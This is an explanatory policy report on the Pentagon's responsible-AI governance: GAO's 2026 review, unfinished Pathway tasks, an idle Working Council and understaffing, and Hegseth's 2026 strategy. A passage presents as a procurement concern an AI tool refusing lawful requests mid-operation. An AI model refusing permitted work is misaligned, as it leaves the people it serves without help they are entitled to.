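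GAO published its own review on 14 October 2026, after two years of work that began with a request in a Senate report. CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 lines as unfinished, which left 35 complete, the same number as 18 months earlier. The department had finished about 1.3 lines a month between the Pathway's release and September 2024, and at that rate it would have completed another 23 by April 2026. Some slowing was likely because the easier tasks probably came first, but that doesn't explain a complete stop. Some offices may also have finished work that nobody entered in the records.

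The department had planned to reach 76 percent by the end of fiscal year 2025 and 84 percent a year later, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026). The article also reports that GAO found the CDAO tracked finished tasks but had no metrics for responsible AI itself, although line 1.1.3 was about metrics.

### What ten projects reported

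GAO also looked at individual projects, surveying ten components about one AI use each between 12 June and 14 August 2025. The components were the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command, and three agencies that deal with military intelligence, mapping and imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. The projects included software that recognizes targets automatically and agentic AI, which can carry out a series of steps with little supervision.

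GAO warned that its results do not apply to the department as a whole. The ten projects it reviewed make up less than 3 percent of the department's 378 known AI uses, and CDAO officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The sample leans toward combat and intelligence. It omits the logistics and health care agencies, for example, so it provides little evidence about AI in supply or medicine.

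The favorable answers were mostly about governance. All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their project. Nine had set up or begun to set up oversight bodies, and seven had done so for oversight activities. However, GAO counted what the components had put into guidance, so a component could qualify before its new board had reviewed any projects. Seven of the ten respondents also said that someone would continuously monitor their system's outputs once it was in use.

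The other three did not know whether anyone would. Four respondents said that none of their project's requirements matched the tenets. This is more serious, because contractors build to the requirements. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out in NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) that some of the projects were at an early stage. That may excuse uncertainty about monitoring, which comes late in a project, but it is a weaker excuse for requirements that don't match the tenets, because requirements are set near the start.

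Six respondents said their offices had identified risks in using the system in operations, and four said theirs had not. Teams are supposed to look for risks under the Toolkit, so the four responses are more worrying than the six, which NPR mentioned as a sign of danger. If an office knows of no risks in a system for military operations, it is more likely that nobody has examined the system closely yet than that it is unusually harmless.

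The officials who gave these answers were all describing their own components' work. They had some reason to make it look good, so their unfavorable answers are probably more reliable than their favorable ones. There also seems to be no similar survey from before the memo, so it is impossible to say how much any of these figures had improved since 2021.

Some respondents explained why good intentions were hard to carry out. According to Bot Mutiny, a Marine Corps respondent said that responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems. This is a serious gap because the CDAO published its toolkit as a public website, where a team working on secret targeting software can't enter its concerns. An Air Force respondent said that companies would not reveal enough about the data and algorithms in their commercial models. Without that information, the traceability principle is difficult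 to apply. Officials also told GAO that they wanted more access to people who knew the department's guidelines.

### The missing staff and the idle Council

In February 2026, only three of the ten authorized posts in the CDAO's Responsible AI Division were filled, or one person for every 126 known uses of AI. GAO's figure does not show whether the other seven posts had always been empty or people had left them. CDAO officials said they were unlikely to fill vacancies while the office was restructuring.

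The Working Council should have made up for some of this by letting the components help one another, but it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials told GAO that the Responsible AI Division had been too busy to organize meetings because of other work, including the generative AI toolkit and government-wide guidance on AI risk. In a 2024 statement, the Department of Defense said that, as part of the government-wide effort, it was helping to lead a White House working group that was adapting the Toolkit for other federal agencies. The division was therefore helping other agencies with responsible AI while its own department's council was not meeting. The officials' explanation is incomplete, because the generative AI toolkit came out on 11 December 2024 and the Council did not meet for another eight months.

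Officials from four components told GAO that, during the gap, they had run into problems that working together could have eased. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its tasks under the Pathway. The Air Force, which was building its own governance structure, struggled to find out what other components had done.

The Council still had no charter after it resumed, although the Pathway had called for one. GAO considered the Council "at risk of lapsing again" and recommended a charter that sets out members' responsibilities and how often they meet. A charter can't force officers to attend, but it would make it clear when they had missed a required meeting. GAO's other recommendation was to address the division's staffing needs.

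The department agreed by email to both recommendations, but a GAO representative confirmed to NPR that it had carried out neither by 22 October. NPR asked the Pentagon when it would act and got no reply. The department seems unlikely to meet the staffing recommendation if its officials still do not expect to hire anyone.

### Earlier warnings

Other reviews had already found similar weaknesses. In November 2024, the department's inspector general reported, in an evaluation of how the CDAO governs and buys AI, that key documents defining the office's role were late, almost three years after the department announced the post. The inspector general's summary added that the lack of policy had caused confusion between the CDAO and the chief information officer, who runs the department's information technology. If both offices think they have the final say on a piece of software, a project team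 may have to satisfy both, or may be able to choose the more lenient one.

The department acted on part of this. Federal News Network reported that the Pentagon had completed an implementation plan and issued a directive setting out the CDAO's role. A more detailed instruction was still in draft, and its timing depended on a separate agency's review.

GAO's earlier work covered the workforce and purchasing. In its workforce review, it recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the department's AI workers. The department partly agreed. In August 2024, the department promised to label the relevant jobs in its personnel records by September 2026, but said it needed more money to finish the work. By September 2025, it had sent GAO nothing further. Until it labels these jobs, the department can't easily tell how many AI testers it has or where it needs more.

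GAO had found that the department lacked guidance on buying AI and had no definite plan or timeline for producing it, according to Airforce Technology. In another review, GAO found that the Pentagon and three civilian agencies were not prepared to collect lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require them to. Those lessons could include which contract terms secure data rights and which testing requirements work. An office facing the Air Force's problem with secretive vendors would benefit from knowing how another office had negotiated better access.

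The table shows the latest known position on the main recommendations.

| Reviewer | Recommendation | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector general | Publish an implementation plan with performance measures | Plan completed |
| Inspector general | Finish the documents defining the CDAO's role | Directive issued; instruction last reported in draft |
| GAO | Set up regular reviews of the AI strategy | Met in March 2024 |
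| GAO | Define and identify the AI workforce | Open in May 2026 |
| GAO | Improve collaboration on AI | Open in May 2026 |
| GAO | Give the Working Council a charter | Agreed; not done by 22 October 2026 |
| GAO | Address the Responsible AI Division's staffing | Agreed; not done by 22 October 2026 |

GAO recorded that the department met the recommendation on strategy reviews by issuing guidance that describes an annual process. Overall, the department has been better at producing documents than at finding people or getting its components to work together. GAO has now suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out the older recommendations on workforce and collaboration. GAO apparently no longer expects the department to carry them out just because it agreed with them.

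### Why the work stalled

The biggest problem was probably weak design. Czyz told NPR that Hicks's order was a memo and "not a department instruction", although people building AI at the Pentagon understood that it mattered. The Council could therefore stop meeting, and a project team could write requirements that ignored the tenets, with little risk of consequences.

The department's 2024 figures suggest the same cause. The CDAO counted its target as achieved because the Responsible AI Division and its partners had completed all the lines they led. If they had, most of the 29 remaining lines belonged to offices that the division could advise but not command, which would also explain why the count stopped where it did.

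The staff shortage made matters worse. With ten people, the division might have managed to run the Council, write the toolkit and press other offices to finish their tasks. But even a full staff would not have controlled the Army's budget or the Navy's contracts.

The problems began before the administration changed in January 2025, so new leadership cannot explain how they started. The Council stopped meeting in late 2024, and the inspector general's criticism also dates from Hicks's time. New leadership may help explain why the problems lasted, since the new leaders were in charge for about 15 of the 18 months in which the number of completed lines of effort did not change.

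The new leaders probably made recovery harder in August 2025, when they took away the CDAO's direct line to the deputy secretary. The CDAO now reports to an under secretary who has many other programs to protect. The officials also expected no new hires because of the restructuring that followed. Still, the Council began meeting again in August, so the new leaders do not seem to have set out to end the work.

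### The January 2026 strategy

In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that gave "responsible AI" a different meaning. As GAO describes the strategy, responsible AI means using models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Usage policies are the conditions AI companies attach to their models, which might, for example, forbid customers to use a model to choose targets. Hegseth also made the objectivity of a model's answers a main criterion for buying it, set new timelines for AI development, and told the department to measure how new AI tools affect its missions.

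His main reason was speed. In a speech at SpaceX that month, which NPR quotes, he called it unacceptable for the department's staffing and committee cycles to take months and years. He expected military AI to be a race for the foreseeable future. He considered moving too slowly more dangerous to the country than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not always behave as people intend.

There is also a reasonable argument that a software vendor should not have a veto over what the armed forces may do, because in a democracy the law and elected officials decide that. Commanders need to know that a tool will not refuse a lawful request in the middle of an operation.

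NPR reports that AI researchers and international organizations have long called for strict regulation of AI in weapons because such weapons could behave unpredictably, endanger soldiers and civilians, and escalate wars quickly. Critics object that Hegseth's definition does little to address these dangers, because a lawful use can still go badly wrong, as when a drone program encounters terrain its training footage did not cover. They add that a company may restrict a use because it knows its model is not good enough for the task, and that deleting the restriction would not improve the model.

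Owen Daniels, an analyst at CSET, disputed the idea that safeguards conflict with military strength. He told Oliverio that responsible AI "should be considered the same as operationally effective AI", since good testing shows operators what a system can and can't do. Hicks made a similar argument in 2021. Hegseth's mission metrics could give Daniels part of what he wants, because a program that often misidentifies trucks will score badly. The metrics are less likely to reveal rare failures, or weaknesses that an enemy waits until a war to exploit.

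The Pentagon designated Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop some of its limits on military use. On 13 October 2026, Anthropic asked the full federal appeals court in Washington to rehear its challenge to the designation, according to Bot Mutiny.

GAO's survey can't show how the new strategy has affected practice, because the components answered it at least five months before Hegseth issued the strategy. GAO updated its project descriptions through March 2026, but only two months had passed since the strategy was issued.

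### Are the memo and the Pathway still in force?

The department does not appear to have rescinded either document. In October 2026, GAO still treated the Pathway as the source of the CDAO's and the components' duties, and the CDAO was still keeping records on the Pathway's 64 lines in April. The department also agreed to write a charter for the Working Council, which would make little sense if it had withdrawn the memo that created the Council. The department's *Pathway to AI Readiness*, a self-assessment guide, directs staff to both the Pathway and the Toolkit, but it is weaker evidence because it is undated.

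EconoTimes reports that Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring existing AI policy guidance into line with his strategy. The CDAO could therefore revise the Pathway, or stop pursuing its 29 unfinished lines of effort, without a formal announcement. For now, Hegseth's and Hicks's meanings of responsible AI exist side by side. A program manager could meet Hegseth's by choosing an objective model without usage limits, but to meet Hicks's she would also have to test the model, train its users and make sure that someone can turn it off.
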